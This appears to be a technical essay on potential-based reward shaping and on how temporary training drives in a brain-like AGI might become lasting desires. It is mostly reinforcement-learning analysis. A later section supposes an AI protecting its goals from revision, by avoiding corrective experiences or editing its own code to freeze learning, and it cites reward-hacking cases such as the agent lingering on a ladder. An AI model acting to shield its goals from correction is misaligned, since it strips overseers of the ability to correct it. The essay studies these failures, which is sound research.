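One could try to infer the robot's goals from its reward function, its state values, or its preferences between actions. *Policy invariance* applies to only some of these. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* catalogues which objects computed from a reward function stay the same under which changes to that function.

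The shaped robot gets a reward of 4.5 for arriving at B, so it looks as if it likes B. Its state values suggest the opposite. Without shaping, it values B at 10 and A at 9, but with shaping it values B at 5 and A at 9. A builder who has been paid half the fee up front is in a similar position. The advance reduces what the builder has left to earn, but it doesn't change how much more they make by finishing the job than by quitting, provided the client would reclaim the advance if they quit.

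The robot's preferences between actions are the same as if there had been no shaping. It prefers docking to going back by 1.9, and going to B over staying at A by 0.9. An agent that acts on its Q-values chooses by these preferences, so the drive has guided learning without changing what the agent ends up choosing, as the designer wanted. But someone who inspected only the critic's state values might conclude that the robot had developed a dislike of B.

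The agent itself could make the same mistake if it plans. Suppose a planner looks one step ahead and scores each option by the learned value of the cell it would end up in. From A, it compares 9 for A with 5 for B and stays put. Without shaping, it would compare 9 with 10 and go. The error comes from ignoring the reward for the step. If the planner adds that reward of 4.5 and discounts the value of the cell it reaches, it correctly prefers going, which is worth 4.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9, to staying, which is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1.

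A result in *Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2011) shows why this repair works for plans of any length. A planner with limited foresight often adds a guess about the future to the last state it imagines. The paper proves that a potential-based reward has the same effect as adding Φ to that state, apart from a constant that depends only on the starting state. For a plan of n steps, the shaping rewards contribute γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀), and the shaped value of the last state contributes γⁿ[V(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ)]. The Φ(sₙ) terms cancel, and every plan loses the same Φ(s₀). A planner that leaves out the shaping rewards instead marks down each plan by γⁿΦ(sₙ), so it is most biased against the states the designer most wanted to promote.

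Whether a brain-like AGI would plan in this faulty way depends on what its critic scores. If the critic scores the plan of walking to B, its estimate can include the reward for arriving, and the comparison is the correct 9 against 8.1. If the agent imagines already standing at B, the critic returns 5. Byrnes's account, in which the value function evaluates plans, is closer to the first case. But people can imagine an outcome without the steps that lead to it, and a machine with a similar design probably could too.

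### Switching the shaping off

Byrnes expects that programmers could turn off a young AGI's curiosity drive once the agent has learned enough. Abruptly turning off potential-based shaping causes problems even in the two-cell corridor.

A robot has learned the shaped Q-values by Q-learning with a learning rate of 1, and it always picks the action with the highest value. The designer now deletes the shaping reward. On the next run, the robot still steps from A to B, because 9 is more than 8.1. It gets no reward for the step, and its best action in B is still worth only 5 in its table, so the value of going to B falls from 9 to 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. The robot then docks, gets the full 10, and corrects the value of docking from 5 to 10.

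On the next run, the robot starts at A, valuing going to B at 4.5 and staying at 8.1, so it stays. Each idle step multiplies the value of staying by 0.9. After six steps that value has fallen to 4.30, and going to B is the better option again. The robot goes, finds that B is now worth 10, and resets the value of going there to 9. It behaves normally from then on. The delay reduced the return on that run from 9 to 4.78.

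These numbers depend on the set-up. With a learning rate of 0.5, the robot idles for four steps, because its estimate for going to B falls less far. A robot that sometimes acts at random might step to B, which would end the idling at once. With a learning rate of 1, any Φ(B) above 1 makes the robot idle.

When potential-based shaping stops, the agent undervalues every state with a positive potential until it revisits that state and corrects its estimate. A machine that had grown up with a potential-based drive towards human company might therefore avoid people for a time after its designers removed the drive. The usual worry about an auxiliary drive is the opposite, that the agent will keep seeking the drive's object after the reward has stopped. A plain bonus can cause this. The robot that got 4.5 for every arrival at B learned that shuttling was worth more than 21 from there, so it would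 keep shuttling for a while after the bonus ended.

Fading the potential out slowly can help. Suppose the designer lowers Φ(B) by 0.5 after each run instead of deleting it. The value of going to B then drops only to 8.55, still above 8.1, and the robot never idles. This works because the robot visits B between reductions. If the potential fades with time while the robot is busy elsewhere, the reductions add up, and the value of going to B drops as far on the next visit as it would after an abrupt deletion. Kakade and Dayan also considered fading in their dopamine model. They expected the learned values to fall with the potential, but cautioned that the guarantee of Ng and colleagues might not hold during fading.

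The designer can correct the learned values exactly by adding Φ back to them when the shaping is withdrawn. The Q-values at B rise from 5 and 3.1 to 10 and 8.1, those at A stay the same, and the robot continues as if it had never had any shaping. With a table, this takes one line of code. With a neural network, the designer could keep the program that computes Φ and add its output to the critic's from then on. In a brain-like AGI, the critic also evaluates imagined situations, but the hardwired code for Φ might respond only to what is actually in front of the agent. The designer would then need a learned predictor of Φ, which would have its own errors.

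She could also leave the shaping on. A fixed potential doesn't harm the preferences of an agent that has learned its values, so the main reason to remove it would be fear that the agent or its planner mishandles the offset.

### Innate values instead of innate rewards

For environments with a limited number of separate states, Wiewiora recommends skipping the shaping reward and using the potential as the initial values in the agent's table. The robot that began with a value of 5 at B learned as fast as the shaped one and ended up with the true values, 9 and 10. It is rewarded only for docking, so there is no shaping reward to remove later, and a planner that uses its state values ranks the states correctly.

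Engineers sometimes do this for agents that face a series of tasks. According to *Constructing a Good Behavior Basis for Transfer using Generalized Policy Updates* (2021), *MaxQInit* (Abel et al., 2018) starts each new task by setting the Q-value of each state and action to the highest value the agent learned for it in any earlier task. Evolution may have used both options. In the learning model in *The power of associative learning and the ontogeny of optimal behaviour*, genes can influence which behaviours an animal tends to choose or learn, as well as which outcomes it finds reinforcing.

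Starting values are hard to set in a brain-like AGI because no one knows in advance which neurons will hold which concept. A starting value has to be in place before the concept exists, whereas an innate reward can come later. For example, a hardwired face detector can trigger reward whenever it fires, and the agent will attach value to whatever concepts it has by then. Müller and Kudenko describe a milder form of the problem in today's neural networks, where setting the initial Q-values can be difficult and undesirable.

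The dopamine model suggests a possible way around this. Kakade and Dayan had a fixed function add the potential to the learned value whenever the stimulus appeared, and let learning adjust the rest. In a brain-like AGI, a hardwired circuit could similarly contribute a first guess about anything it can detect, such as a face or a steep drop. The agent's total value would be the guess plus a learned correction, and with enough experience the total would approach the true value. The arithmetic is the same as in shaping, but the innate part counts as an estimate of reward rather than as reward, so the offset never appears in the total. If the designer later removed the circuit, however, the learned correction would remain without the guess it was correcting, and the robot would idle at A as before.

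An innate value also lasts until experience replaces it, which may never happen in places the agent doesn't go. Values that are too high tend to be corrected because they attract the agent, which then learns the true value, while values that are too low keep it away. Wiewiora cites earlier work on goal-reaching tasks, which found that when starting values are below the true ones, the time needed to find the goal even once can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. In environments without randomness, starting values that are too high keep that growth polynomial, which is far slower. By his equivalence, a shaping reward with a badly chosen potential can cause the same problem.

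## Does the guarantee hold for an agent that never stops learning?

The 1999 theorem assumes a fixed potential and a known discount factor. A brain-like AGI would learn throughout its life, its drives would probably change as it developed, and how it discounts future rewards may be unknown.

Some changes over a long life don't break the guarantee, such as the owners moving the dock or opening a new wing. An agent that runs without a break also has no episode endings except being switched off, when the potential must be zero, as in any other terminal state. Otherwise, an agent that expected to be switched off soon would have a reason to wait in a high-potential place. The program therefore has to set the potential to zero and subtract the drop from the agent's reward before the power goes off.

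### A potential that changes over time

Many drives weaken with exposure and recover with absence. Suppose Φ(B) in the two-cell corridor is 5 when the robot arrives, falls to 2 while it is there, and recovers after it leaves. A programmer who uses the current potentials at every step would add 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 to the robot's reward for entering B but subtract only 2 for leaving. Each loop from A is therefore worth 4.5 − 0.9 × 2 = 2.7. Shuttling forever is worth 2.7 / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 14.2, while going to the dock is worth 4.5 + 0.9 × (10 − 2) = 11.7, so the best policy is never to dock.

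Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that better bookkeeping prevents this. Their shaping reward is

F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

where t is the time at which the agent arrived in the old state s, and t′ is the time at which it arrives in the new state s′. The robot now pays 5 for leaving B, because 5 was the potential when it got there, whatever has happened to the potential since. Each credit therefore meets a charge based on the same number, and the sum telescopes to −Φ(s₀, t₀) as before. Shuttling is worth 0 again and docking is worth 9. The hardwired code only has to remember one number from each step to the next.

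An agent can settle on a policy even if its potential never stops changing. Some researchers had thought that the reward function had to stop changing first, so Devlin and Kudenko tested the worst case they could think of. Their agent had to get through a maze whose shortest route took 41 steps. Every time it entered a cell, the program gave that cell a new random potential between 0 and 50. In another version, the random potentials tended to be higher further from the goal, which encouraged the agent to move away from it. Over 100 repetitions of 1,000 episodes each, agents with either kind of potential learned the 41-step route, though they took longer than agents with no shaping.

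The result also covers a drive that fades with age, which Kakade and Dayan had worried about in their dopamine model. The best policy stays the same as the drive fades, although the agent still has to relearn its values as the offset shrinks. For tasks that never end, Bahrpeyma adds the condition that the potential must stay within fixed limits over time as well as across states. A designer who kept strengthening a drive so that the agent never got used to it could break this condition.

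Wiewiora's alternative to shaping, which is to set the agent's starting values, doesn't work when the potential changes. Devlin and Kudenko proved that no starting values can have the same effect as a changing potential, because they would have to include changes that haven't happened yet. So a designer who wants a drive to respond to how the agent develops can't build it in as an innate value.

### A potential that depends on the learner

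The random potentials in the maze experiment were unrelated to what the agent was thinking, whereas drives like curiosity and approval depend on what it has learned.

Bahrpeyma separates several cases by what the potential depends on. If the potential follows a schedule fixed in advance, the guarantee holds for an agent that keeps track of its state and the time. If it depends on a belief, such as the probability that the dock is in the basement, the guarantee holds for an agent that keeps track of its state and that belief, provided the belief sums up everything that matters about the past. If it depends on the learner's own value estimates, stored experiences or current policy, the guarantee applies only to an enlarged problem whose state includes all of the learner's internals that the potential depends on. Bahrpeyma says this does not imply that the best policies in the original environment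 stay the same, and warns against claiming that they do.

The guarantee can fail even though the shaping rewards still telescope along whatever life the agent leads, because the agent may not be learning in the problem for which the guarantee holds. Suppose the corridor robot keeps a table with one value for each action in each cell, and the potential of B depends on the robot's mood, an internal variable that the table leaves out. The potential is 5 on some visits and 1 on others. Suppose the mood also affects the robot's choices, so that it mostly docks when the potential is 5 and mostly goes back to A when it is 1. Docking then gets a learned value close to 10 − 5 = 5. If the value of A is 9, going back gets a value close to 0.9 × 9 − 1 = 7.1. The table now favours going back, although docking is really better by 1.9.

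If the potential had been the same for both actions, it would have cancelled out of the comparison. It doesn't cancel here because the mood influences both the charge and the choice, and the robot can't represent the mood. An agent that could represent it would learn separate values for each mood and get the right answer. A brain-like AGI could represent some of its internal states, but no agent can include a complete record of its own memory and synapses in the situation it is evaluating.

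Bahrpeyma describes researchers making this kind of mistake. In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed turning arbitrary advice into safe shaping by learning an extra value function and using it as a changing potential. Behboudian and colleagues later showed, in theory and in experiments, that the method can change which policy is best. Their replacement leaves the reward alone and advises the agent on which action to pick, gradually reducing the advice's influence.

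### Treating the whole of learning as one policy

*BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) enlarges the state as far as possible. It uses a *Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process*, in which the agent starts out not knowing which environment it is in but has a *prior*, a probability for each environment it might face. The agent's state at any moment consists of its physical situation plus its entire history of observations, actions and rewards. A learning algorithm is then a policy on these larger states, because it is a rule for choosing an action given everything that has happened so far. The best such policy, called *Bayes-optimal*, earns the highest expected return from the beginning of the agent's life, including whatever it loses while learning.

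In their example, a caterpillar hatches on a weed. It can eat there for a reward of 21, or lose 5 by crawling to a nearby bush. Butterflies usually lay their eggs on the best food available, but 10% of the time the bush is better. A Bayes-optimal caterpillar takes into account that if the bush is bare, it can crawl back and will know never to leave again.

Since the history contains everything the agent has learned, a potential on histories can reward the agent for gaining knowledge as well as for reaching places. The shaping reward is still γφ(history now) − φ(history one step ago). Lidayan and colleagues extended the 1999 theorem from policies to learning algorithms. They proved that adding a reward of this form never changes which learning algorithms are Bayes-optimal, and that no other form is safe for every problem.

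Lidayan and colleagues tested it on *meta-learning*, in which an outer learning process improves an inner one. The inner learner was a neural network that played a slot machine with two arms for ten pulls. One arm paid out 90% of the time and the other 10%, and the network didn't know which was which. Early in training, the networks switched arms too much, so the researchers gave the outer process an extra reward based on how often the network pulled the first arm that had paid out. When they used this count as a potential, the outer process found good strategies sooner and still ended up with the best one. When they used the count itself as a reward, the outer process settled on networks that stuck with the first arm to pay out, even if it was the 10% arm.

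This guarantee is exact for a learner that never stops, but it assumes that only the outer process receives the shaping rewards, while the inner learner receives only the real ones. An engineer searching through many AGI designs could use shaping in this way. An innate drive is different because it rewards the agent itself during its life.

The guarantee also covers the learning strategy that does best on average across the environments in the prior. Lidayan and colleagues point out that a learner following this strategy may never find the best policy for its actual environment. For example, a caterpillar that discounts the future steeply will stay on its weed and never find out that the bush was better.

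They proved a weaker guarantee for an ordinary agent that receives the shaping rewards itself. If the potential is bounded and never decreases during training, then for any margin of error, there is some point in training after which the best policy under the shaped reward is within that margin of the true best. This is because a bounded potential can't keep rising by noticeable amounts, and once it has nearly stopped rising, no policy can gain much by pushing it higher.

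They illustrated this with a standard test called Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth in a valley to build up enough speed to reach a flag at the top. When the program rewarded the car for its distance from the bottom, the agent learned to avoid the flag and keep collecting the reward. Using the current distance as a potential fixed that, but the agent learned no faster than it did without the potential, possibly because it lost the credit each time the car rolled back. The agent learned to reach the flag sooner when the potential was a smoothed record of the greatest distance the car had reached so far, which can rise but never fall.

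A valley has a fixed width, so the record soon levels off. An AGI's knowledge might keep growing for decades, and the theorem gives no estimate of how long it will take to level off. Until then, the shaped reward may favour a policy that is not the best. A designer could make the potential level off early by giving it a low ceiling, but then the drive would also stop encouraging new learning early.

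### What happens if the agent discounts differently

If the designer gets the agent's discount factor wrong, simple algebra gives the exact error. Suppose the agent discounts by g while the designer uses γ. The shaping reward splits into two parts:

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) = [gΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (γ − g)Φ(s′)

The part in brackets is correct shaping for this agent, so it telescopes and does not change the optimal policy. The other part adds (γ − g)Φ(s′) to the reward on every step. If γ is larger than g, this term keeps rewarding the agent for being in states with a high potential. An agent that stays in such a state forever receives a total of (γ − g)Φ / (1 − g) from it, discounted by g.

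Suppose the robot's office block has a kitchen where people gather, and the designer gives it a potential of 20 to help the robot get used to company. All other potentials are zero, and the dock is two steps away. The robot discounts by 0.9, but the designer has assumed 0.99. If the robot leaves at once, it loses 20 and then docks for 10, for a total of −20 + 0.9 × 10 = −11. If it stays, its reward is only 0.99 × 20 − 20 = −0.2 per step, for a total of −2. So it stays in the kitchen until its battery runs out. With the correct factor, the robot would lose 2 per step by staying, for a total of −20, so it would leave. The residue is the difference between the two cases, which is 0.09 × 20 = 1.8 per step, or 18 in total.

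The mistake would be hard to spot from the reward signal, because the robot gets a small negative reward for every step in the kitchen. The kitchen attracts it only because that penalty is smaller than it should be.

If the robot is more patient than the designer assumed, the residue is negative and the drive repels it from the very thing it was meant to favour. With a robot that discounts by 0.99 and a shaping factor of 0.9, going into the kitchen brings 18 and leaving on the next step costs 0.99 × 20 = 19.8, so even the briefest visit loses 1.8. (If the potential is negative, all of these signs are reversed.)

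A small error in the discount factor matters more for a patient agent. If g is 0.5 and γ is 0.51, staying forever in a state is worth an extra 2% of its potential. If g is 0.98 and γ is 0.99, the error is the same size, but staying is worth an extra 50% of the potential. An AGI that plans years ahead would have to discount each moment very little, so its designer would need to know its discount factor very precisely.

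Some theorists drop discounting for agents that never stop and judge them by their average reward per step. *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (2023) uses the plain difference, Φ(s′) − Φ(s), for these agents. This is correct when the agent doesn't discount, because the shaping reward for any loop then adds up to zero, but the same formula made the corridor robot shuttle forever when Φ(B) was 30. If the designer multiplied Φ(s′) by 0.99 instead, an agent that doesn't discount would lose 1% of the potential on every step.

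An agent may not have one fixed discount factor. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, cite evidence from psychology, economics and neuroscience that humans and animals discount *hyperbolically*. A reward t steps away gets the weight 1/(1 + kt), where k sets how steeply the weight falls. They built an artificial agent that approximates hyperbolic discounting by learning value functions for several discount factors together. They also found that learning several horizons at once often improved a strong existing agent, so engineers might choose such a design for its performance alone.

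If a drive sends the same shaping reward to all of these value functions, each gets its own residue, and one choice of γ can cancel only one of these residues. The short-sighted value functions then overvalue high-potential states, and the far-sighted ones undervalue them. An engineer could fix this by giving each value function a shaping reward that uses that function's discount factor. Shaping would then lower every value function by Φ(s), and any weighted average of them would still rank the actions correctly. To do this, the engineer would need separate access to each value function and would have to know its discount factor.

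For a truly hyperbolic agent with only one value function, no constant γ works. With k = 1 and γ = 0.9, for example, the agent plans by adding the potential of the state it reaches after t steps with weight 0.9/t and subtracting it with weight 1/(t + 1). The net weight is +0.4 for the next state and about +0.12 for the one after that, reaches zero at the ninth step, and is slightly negative from then on. Going by the shaping reward alone, a robot in the kitchen would plan to stay for about nine steps and then leave. But nine steps later it would repeat the calculation from the new present and again plan to leave in nine steps.

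### The policy the agent actually learns

Even if a designer satisfies every condition so far, an agent that is still learning may be far from the best policy. Khabibullaev and Dandekar showed how large the gap can be in 160 training runs, with the main comparisons and statistical tests fixed in advance. Their agents had no memory and saw either 7 by 7 or 5 by 5 cells of a 9 by 9 grid. The conditions differed only in view size and reward.

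Without shaping, the agents in the lava maze soon learned to avoid the lava. Most of their later failures were timeouts, and in 88% of these the agent never got through the gap in the lava. The shortest-path potential helped because it guided agents through the gap. Each figure in the table is based on ten runs. Average success is the share of test mazes solved, averaged over all of training, and early deaths are the share of episodes in the first sixth of training that ended in lava.

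| Added reward | Average success, 7×7 view | Average success, 5×5 view | Early deaths, 7×7 view | Early deaths, 5×5 view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56 | 0.44 | 23% | 19% |
| Shortest-path potential | 0.84 | 0.79 | 29% | 43% |
| Straight-line potential | 0.45 | 0.45 | 53% | 58% |
| Plain bonus for progress | 0.00 | not tested | 8% | not tested |

The shortest-path potential had a clear advantage over no shaping with the smaller view, but with the larger view the advantage was only just statistically significant. The plain bonus failed completely. Its agents had a low death rate only because they spent almost every episode going round in loops.

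The early deaths matter more for a lifelong learner than for these agents. A grid-world agent that burns starts again a moment later, and by the end of training its early deaths have done it no harm, but a robot that learns in the real world may not get to start again. The extra deaths come from the zero potential at terminal states, which would affect other inexperienced learners too. A designer could avoid the problem by making the potential positive everywhere else, but the agent would then receive a penalty for stepping into the goal, which weakens the signal it most needs.

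Correct shaping can also make learning worse. In the other maze, where a wall replaced the lava, agents with the 5 by 5 view succeeded in every run without shaping. The straight-line potential slowed them down. The shortest-path potential trapped some of them in loops, which ruined three runs in ten, and still two in ten after Khabibullaev and Dandekar raised the potential. The agents had no memory, so they couldn't notice when they returned to the same place. A brain-like AGI could, so this failure is less worrying for it than the early deaths.

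Shaping can also permanently change an agent's final behaviour when several agents learn together. The best policy for each agent then depends on what the others do, so theorists look for a *Nash equilibrium*, a combination of policies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. Devlin and Kudenko proved that shaping with a changing potential leaves the set of equilibria the same, but it can affect which one the agents reach.

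In their example, two agents play a game in which the first can choose a safe option worth 5. Otherwise both agents pick one of two actions, and they get 10 if their choices match and −10 if they don't. Agents without shaping learned to get the 10 in fewer than one run in ten and otherwise settled for the 5. Agents that each received shaping from their own random potentials learned to get the 10 more often, and they never settled on the −10. Shaping improved the outcome here, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will. An AGI would grow up among people and other machines, and a drive that passed every test in this section could still push it towards one lasting set of habits with them rather than another.

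The guarantee is also less certain for modern agents, which learn with neural networks and stored experiences. If the potential comes from the agent's own value estimates, those estimates affect the reward used to train them. Bahrpeyma notes that researchers have analysed this feedback loop for agents that use tables, but that their results don't cover neural networks.

Many agents also learn from a *replay buffer*, a store of past experiences that they reuse. If the potential has changed since an experience was stored, its shaping reward is out of date. Suppose the robot stored a loop from A to B and back when Φ(B) was 5, and Φ(B) has since risen to 8. If the program updates only the credit for arriving, the loop's total shaping reward is 7.2 − 0.9 × 5 = 2.7, and the robot learns that going back and forth earns reward. Updating the charge for leaving as well brings the total back to zero.

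*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* describes a system that recalculates all its stored shaping rewards each time it revises the potential. An AI model that can interpret images compares pictures of the robot's progress, and a network learns the potential from those comparisons. The paper bases its guarantee on Devlin and Kudenko's theorem. On Bahrpeyma's analysis, that theorem covers rewards as the agent received them at the time, so it doesn't apply to recalculated ones. The older theorem for fixed potentials applies after each revision, but only until the next one, so the agent is solving a series of slightly different problems. Keeping the original rewards satisfies Devlin and Kudenko's theorem, but the agent then learns from a mixture of old and new potentials. Bahrpeyma found no controlled study of which choice works better. A brain-like AGI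 that learned from its memories would face the same choice, between remembering how rewarding an event was at the time and judging it again by its present drives.

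## How can a temporary training signal become something the agent wants for itself?

Suppose the designer of the office robot adds a temporary drive that makes the kitchen rewarding, because people gather there and the robot needs to get used to company. Once it has, she deletes the drive. Years later the robot still goes out of its way to sit with people, although nothing rewards it for doing so. This would be *absorption*, in which a temporary training signal becomes a terminal desire.

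The argument that this could happen in a brain-like AGI goes like this:

1. The agent chooses between plans by its learned values, not by its reward function.
2. Those values attach to whatever concepts were active when reward exceeded expectation.
3. The agent never revises some of them.
4. A value that an auxiliary drive created can therefore go on steering the agent after the drive has served its purpose.

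The argument starts from Byrnes's account of actor-critic agents. His *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* compares a model-based learner to an agent with desires plus a little demon that uses the TD error to edit them. The demon doesn't understand the world or the designer's purpose, so it relies on rules of thumb, such as crediting whatever the agent is thinking about at the time. A robot that gets an unexpected reward among people drinking coffee may therefore come to value people, the kitchen, or the smell of coffee.

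The claim that some values are never revised is much easier to doubt. The same demon lowers desirability when reward falls short of expectation, so a value that no longer leads to reward should fade.

### Motives that outlive their origins

In *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, Allport (1937) argued that adult motives grow out of earlier ones but no longer depend on them. He was objecting to the view, held by many psychologists, that every adult motive can be traced to a few instincts. For example, a man who went to sea to earn a living may still long for it after becoming a wealthy banker. A student who takes a course because the hour is convenient may end up absorbed in the subject for life.

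Such stories don't show that a motive can survive without any reward. The student may keep going because the subject satisfies curiosity, and the banker may miss adventure. In that case, another innate drive now maintains the old value, which would fade if that drive stopped too. This would still be a problem for the robot's designer, who can delete the kitchen drive but may not know which other drives now support the habit.

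Allport also cited animal experiments. In one, a researcher irritated rats' ears with collodion, a solution that dries to a film, and the rats began to clean their ears more often. A month after the experiment began, they were still doing so, although a microscope showed no trace of irritation. Allport did not know whether the habit was permanent. He also conceded that a dog stops salivating at a bell unless food follows at least some of the time. His main exceptions to this kind of fading were phobias, which can last a lifetime after a single accident or battle.

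Byrnes used to argue that means might turn into ends so easily because the brain has no deep distinction between the two, and handles an appealing thought the same way whatever made it appealing. When he first had a smartphone, he took it out only to check Twitter, but after a while he was reaching into his pocket without knowing why. In January 2026 he withdrew this passage as wrong, confused or redundant, so the case for absorption shouldn't rely on it. The case requires only that a value can outlast the reason for it, which researchers can test in rats.

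### Rats that work for a cue

The relevant experiments are in a review by the psychologist Francesco Rigoli, *On the origin of the reward function* (2026). Parkinson and colleagues (2005) repeatedly showed rats a visual cue followed by sugar water. They then gave the rats the sugar together with lithium chloride, which made them ill and put them off it. Finally, they let the rats press a lever that produced the cue and no sugar. The rats pressed it anyway. They couldn't have been after the sugar, so Rigoli concludes that the cue had become valuable in itself. (He counts such learned incentives as part of the reward function. In the terms used here, they belong to the value function.)

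This experiment is the clearest evidence that a means can become an end, but a simple TD learner would behave the same way. The rats had not seen the cue since the sugar became disgusting, so the cue's stored value had not had a chance to fall. The experiment shows that a value can be out of date, but it doesn't show that the value will last. In fact, rats gradually stop working for a cue if food never follows it.

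Some evidence suggests the old value can survive even this. In related experiments, animals that had stopped responding to a cue in one chamber responded again when they met it in another. According to Rigoli, it is unknown whether this also happens with cues that animals work for. If it does, a drive's influence could disappear in the laboratory and return after the robot is delivered.

Learned values also seem to depend less on the original reward the further they are from it. Rescorla (1980) taught animals that a light predicted food, and then, without any food, that a tone predicted the light. After he made the food unattractive, the animals no longer responded to the light but still responded to the tone. An auxiliary drive in an AGI might give rise to long chains of this kind, such as from the kitchen to conversation to jokes.

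The animals' indifference to the light also shows that brains can treat some things purely as means. Burke and colleagues (2008) found that damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead, impaired rats' pursuit of a cue as a route to food but not their pursuit of the cue for itself. If a brain-like AGI had a similar physical division between the two kinds of wanting, its designer might be able to tell them apart.

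Rigoli also cites research finding that people acquire their ethical values by adolescence and largely keep them. He takes this as a hint that learned incentives form early and then resist change. The evidence is only suggestive, because most adults stay among people who approve of the values they grew up with, and that approval may maintain those values. If learned incentives do form early and last, that would matter a good deal for auxiliary drives, since designers need these drives most when an agent is young.

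### How a value can escape correction

A learner corrects a value only when it meets the relevant situation and notices an error, so a value can survive if either condition isn't met.

The simplest way for a liking to outlast its training signal is for the situation never to come up again. The banker no longer goes to sea, so he never finds out whether he would still enjoy it. If the owners move the robot to a warehouse without people, its liking for company will stay as it was when it moved.

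An agent can also avoid a situation on purpose, as people do when they refuse an addictive drug. Byrnes calls this "deliberate incomplete exploration" in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025). The refusal protects existing desires by preventing a new one from forming. An AGI could also avoid an experience that it expected to remove an existing desire. It might even protect its desires directly by editing its own code to set the learning rate to zero, which is much easier than brain surgery.

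Agents with goals for the distant future generally have a reason to protect those goals from change. Byrnes imagines a man leading a long campaign for nuclear disarmament who refuses a drug that would leave him blissfully content with the world as it is, because his project would then fail. Byrnes thinks protecting one's goals is a strong default but not inevitable, since people often welcome changes in their desires and call it growing wiser. He wouldn't mind coming to prefer strawberry ice cream to chocolate, but he would mind very much if his brainstem gradually made him stop loving his children. Similarly, a robot that merely enjoys the kitchen has little reason to protect that preference, but if it has come to want a future in which everyone always has company, it has a reason to protect that goal.

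Some reactions can persist without the agent planning to keep them. Byrnes thinks that Thought Assessors, the brain's small learned predictors, can also trigger the gut reactions they predict. Someone terrified of spiders feels alarm at a harmless one, and the alarm seems to confirm that the spider was alarming, so the fear may survive thousands of such encounters. The blogger Scott Alexander calls this a "trapped prior". An auxiliary drive that worked through a predictor like this could keep giving reward because the agent expected it.

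Byrnes calls another source of persistence "Finders Keepers". Once a concept predicts a reward well, there is no prediction error left, so nothing else gets credit for the reward. For example, a child learns that eating candy feels good. Later the child learns that certain brain signals predict the same feeling, but doesn't start to crave the signals, because candy already has the credit. The earliest predictor is therefore hard to displace while the reward keeps coming. This doesn't protect a value after the designer deletes the drive, because the expected reward then fails to arrive and the prediction errors return.

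### Potential-based shaping and the first surprise

With potential-based shaping, the agent eventually learns an offset that cancels the added reward. A small example shows what it values before then.

Each morning the robot chooses between the kitchen, which has a potential of 5 but no reward, and a workbench, where it already knows it will get a reward of 1. Either trip ends the run, and all other potentials are zero. With a discount factor of 0.9, entering the kitchen adds 4.5. Leaving one step later subtracts 5, which discounts to 4.5, so the visit is worth nothing, like the loop from A in the corridor. The robot starts with a value of zero for the kitchen, and each correction closes half the gap. The table shows its first six visits and the value it would learn from a plain bonus of 4.5 with no penalty for leaving.

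| Visit | Surprise on entering | Learned value of going | Learned value with a plain bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +4.5 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| 2 | 0 | 2.25 | 3.38 |
| 3 | −1.13 | 1.69 | 3.94 |
| 4 | −1.13 | 1.13 | 4.22 |
| 5 | −0.84 | 0.70 | 4.36 |
| 6 | −0.56 | 0.42 | 4.43 |

Entering the kitchen is a pleasant surprise only on the first visit. After that, the robot learns about the penalty for leaving, which brings the value of going back towards zero. After five visits it prefers the workbench, as it should. With the plain bonus, the robot instead likes the kitchen more with every visit.

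Longer learning strengthens the unwanted desire under a plain bonus but removes it under potential-based shaping. The danger with shaping is that learning stops too soon. If the owners close the kitchen after the second visit, or the designer freezes the robot's values at that point, the robot will keep valuing the kitchen at 2.25, more than twice as much as its work. The theorem doesn't help here because the robot never finishes learning.

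The example takes only five visits because the charge comes one step after the credit. In a brain-like AGI, a step might be a fraction of a second and a visit might last an hour. In simple TD learning, the effect of a loss moves back only one step per visit, so the charge for leaving could take thousands of visits to affect the decision to go. A critic that judged whole plans could be much quicker. The credit and the charge may also attach to different concepts, since the robot is thinking about people when it arrives and about going when it leaves, so a robot whose learning stopped at that stage might love meeting people and hate leaving them.

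### What happens if a means counts as an end

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows that an unwanted terminal desire can lead to the worst possible outcome, even when its object is something useful. Such a desire may also be harmless. For example, an agent that likes sharpening knives for its own sake may still be a good cook.

The model has three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state, and when it tries to leave, it succeeds with a small probability ε per step. It then reaches an instrumental state, where it receives a reward of −1 per step. From there it can stay or move to a terminal goal, which gives a large reward M and sends it back to the common state. An agent's score is its average reward per step, without discounting.

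Suppose ε is 1/100 and M is 20. A round trip takes 102 steps on average and earns 20 − 1 = 19, or about 0.19 per step. Now suppose a small error in the reward function gives the instrumental state a reward of 1 instead of −1. Under this faulty function, a round trip earns 21, or about 0.21 per step, but staying in the instrumental state earns 1 per step. The agent therefore stays there forever, and its true reward is −1 per step, the lowest any policy can get.

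Marklund and colleagues measure this mistake by how much of the value function is mixed into the reward function. They prove that for any fixed degree of mixing, however small, the agent ends up with the worst policy if M is large enough and ε is small enough. With the numbers above, a mixture of about 6% value and 94% true reward is enough. The result requires an environment where the great prize is hard to revisit and the stepping stone is easy to occupy.

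They also prove that a common way of learning rewards from human choices can produce the mistake. If people choose between two next steps based on what they expect to follow, but the algorithm assumes they choose based on immediate reward, the algorithm learns the value function and treats it as the reward. In an experiment by Ibarz and colleagues (2018), an agent with a learned reward function played the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. The agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there.

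Potential-based shaping avoids this trap even when the potential is the value function itself. Staying in the instrumental state doesn't change the potential, so the agent still loses 1 point of reward per step there and has no reason to linger.

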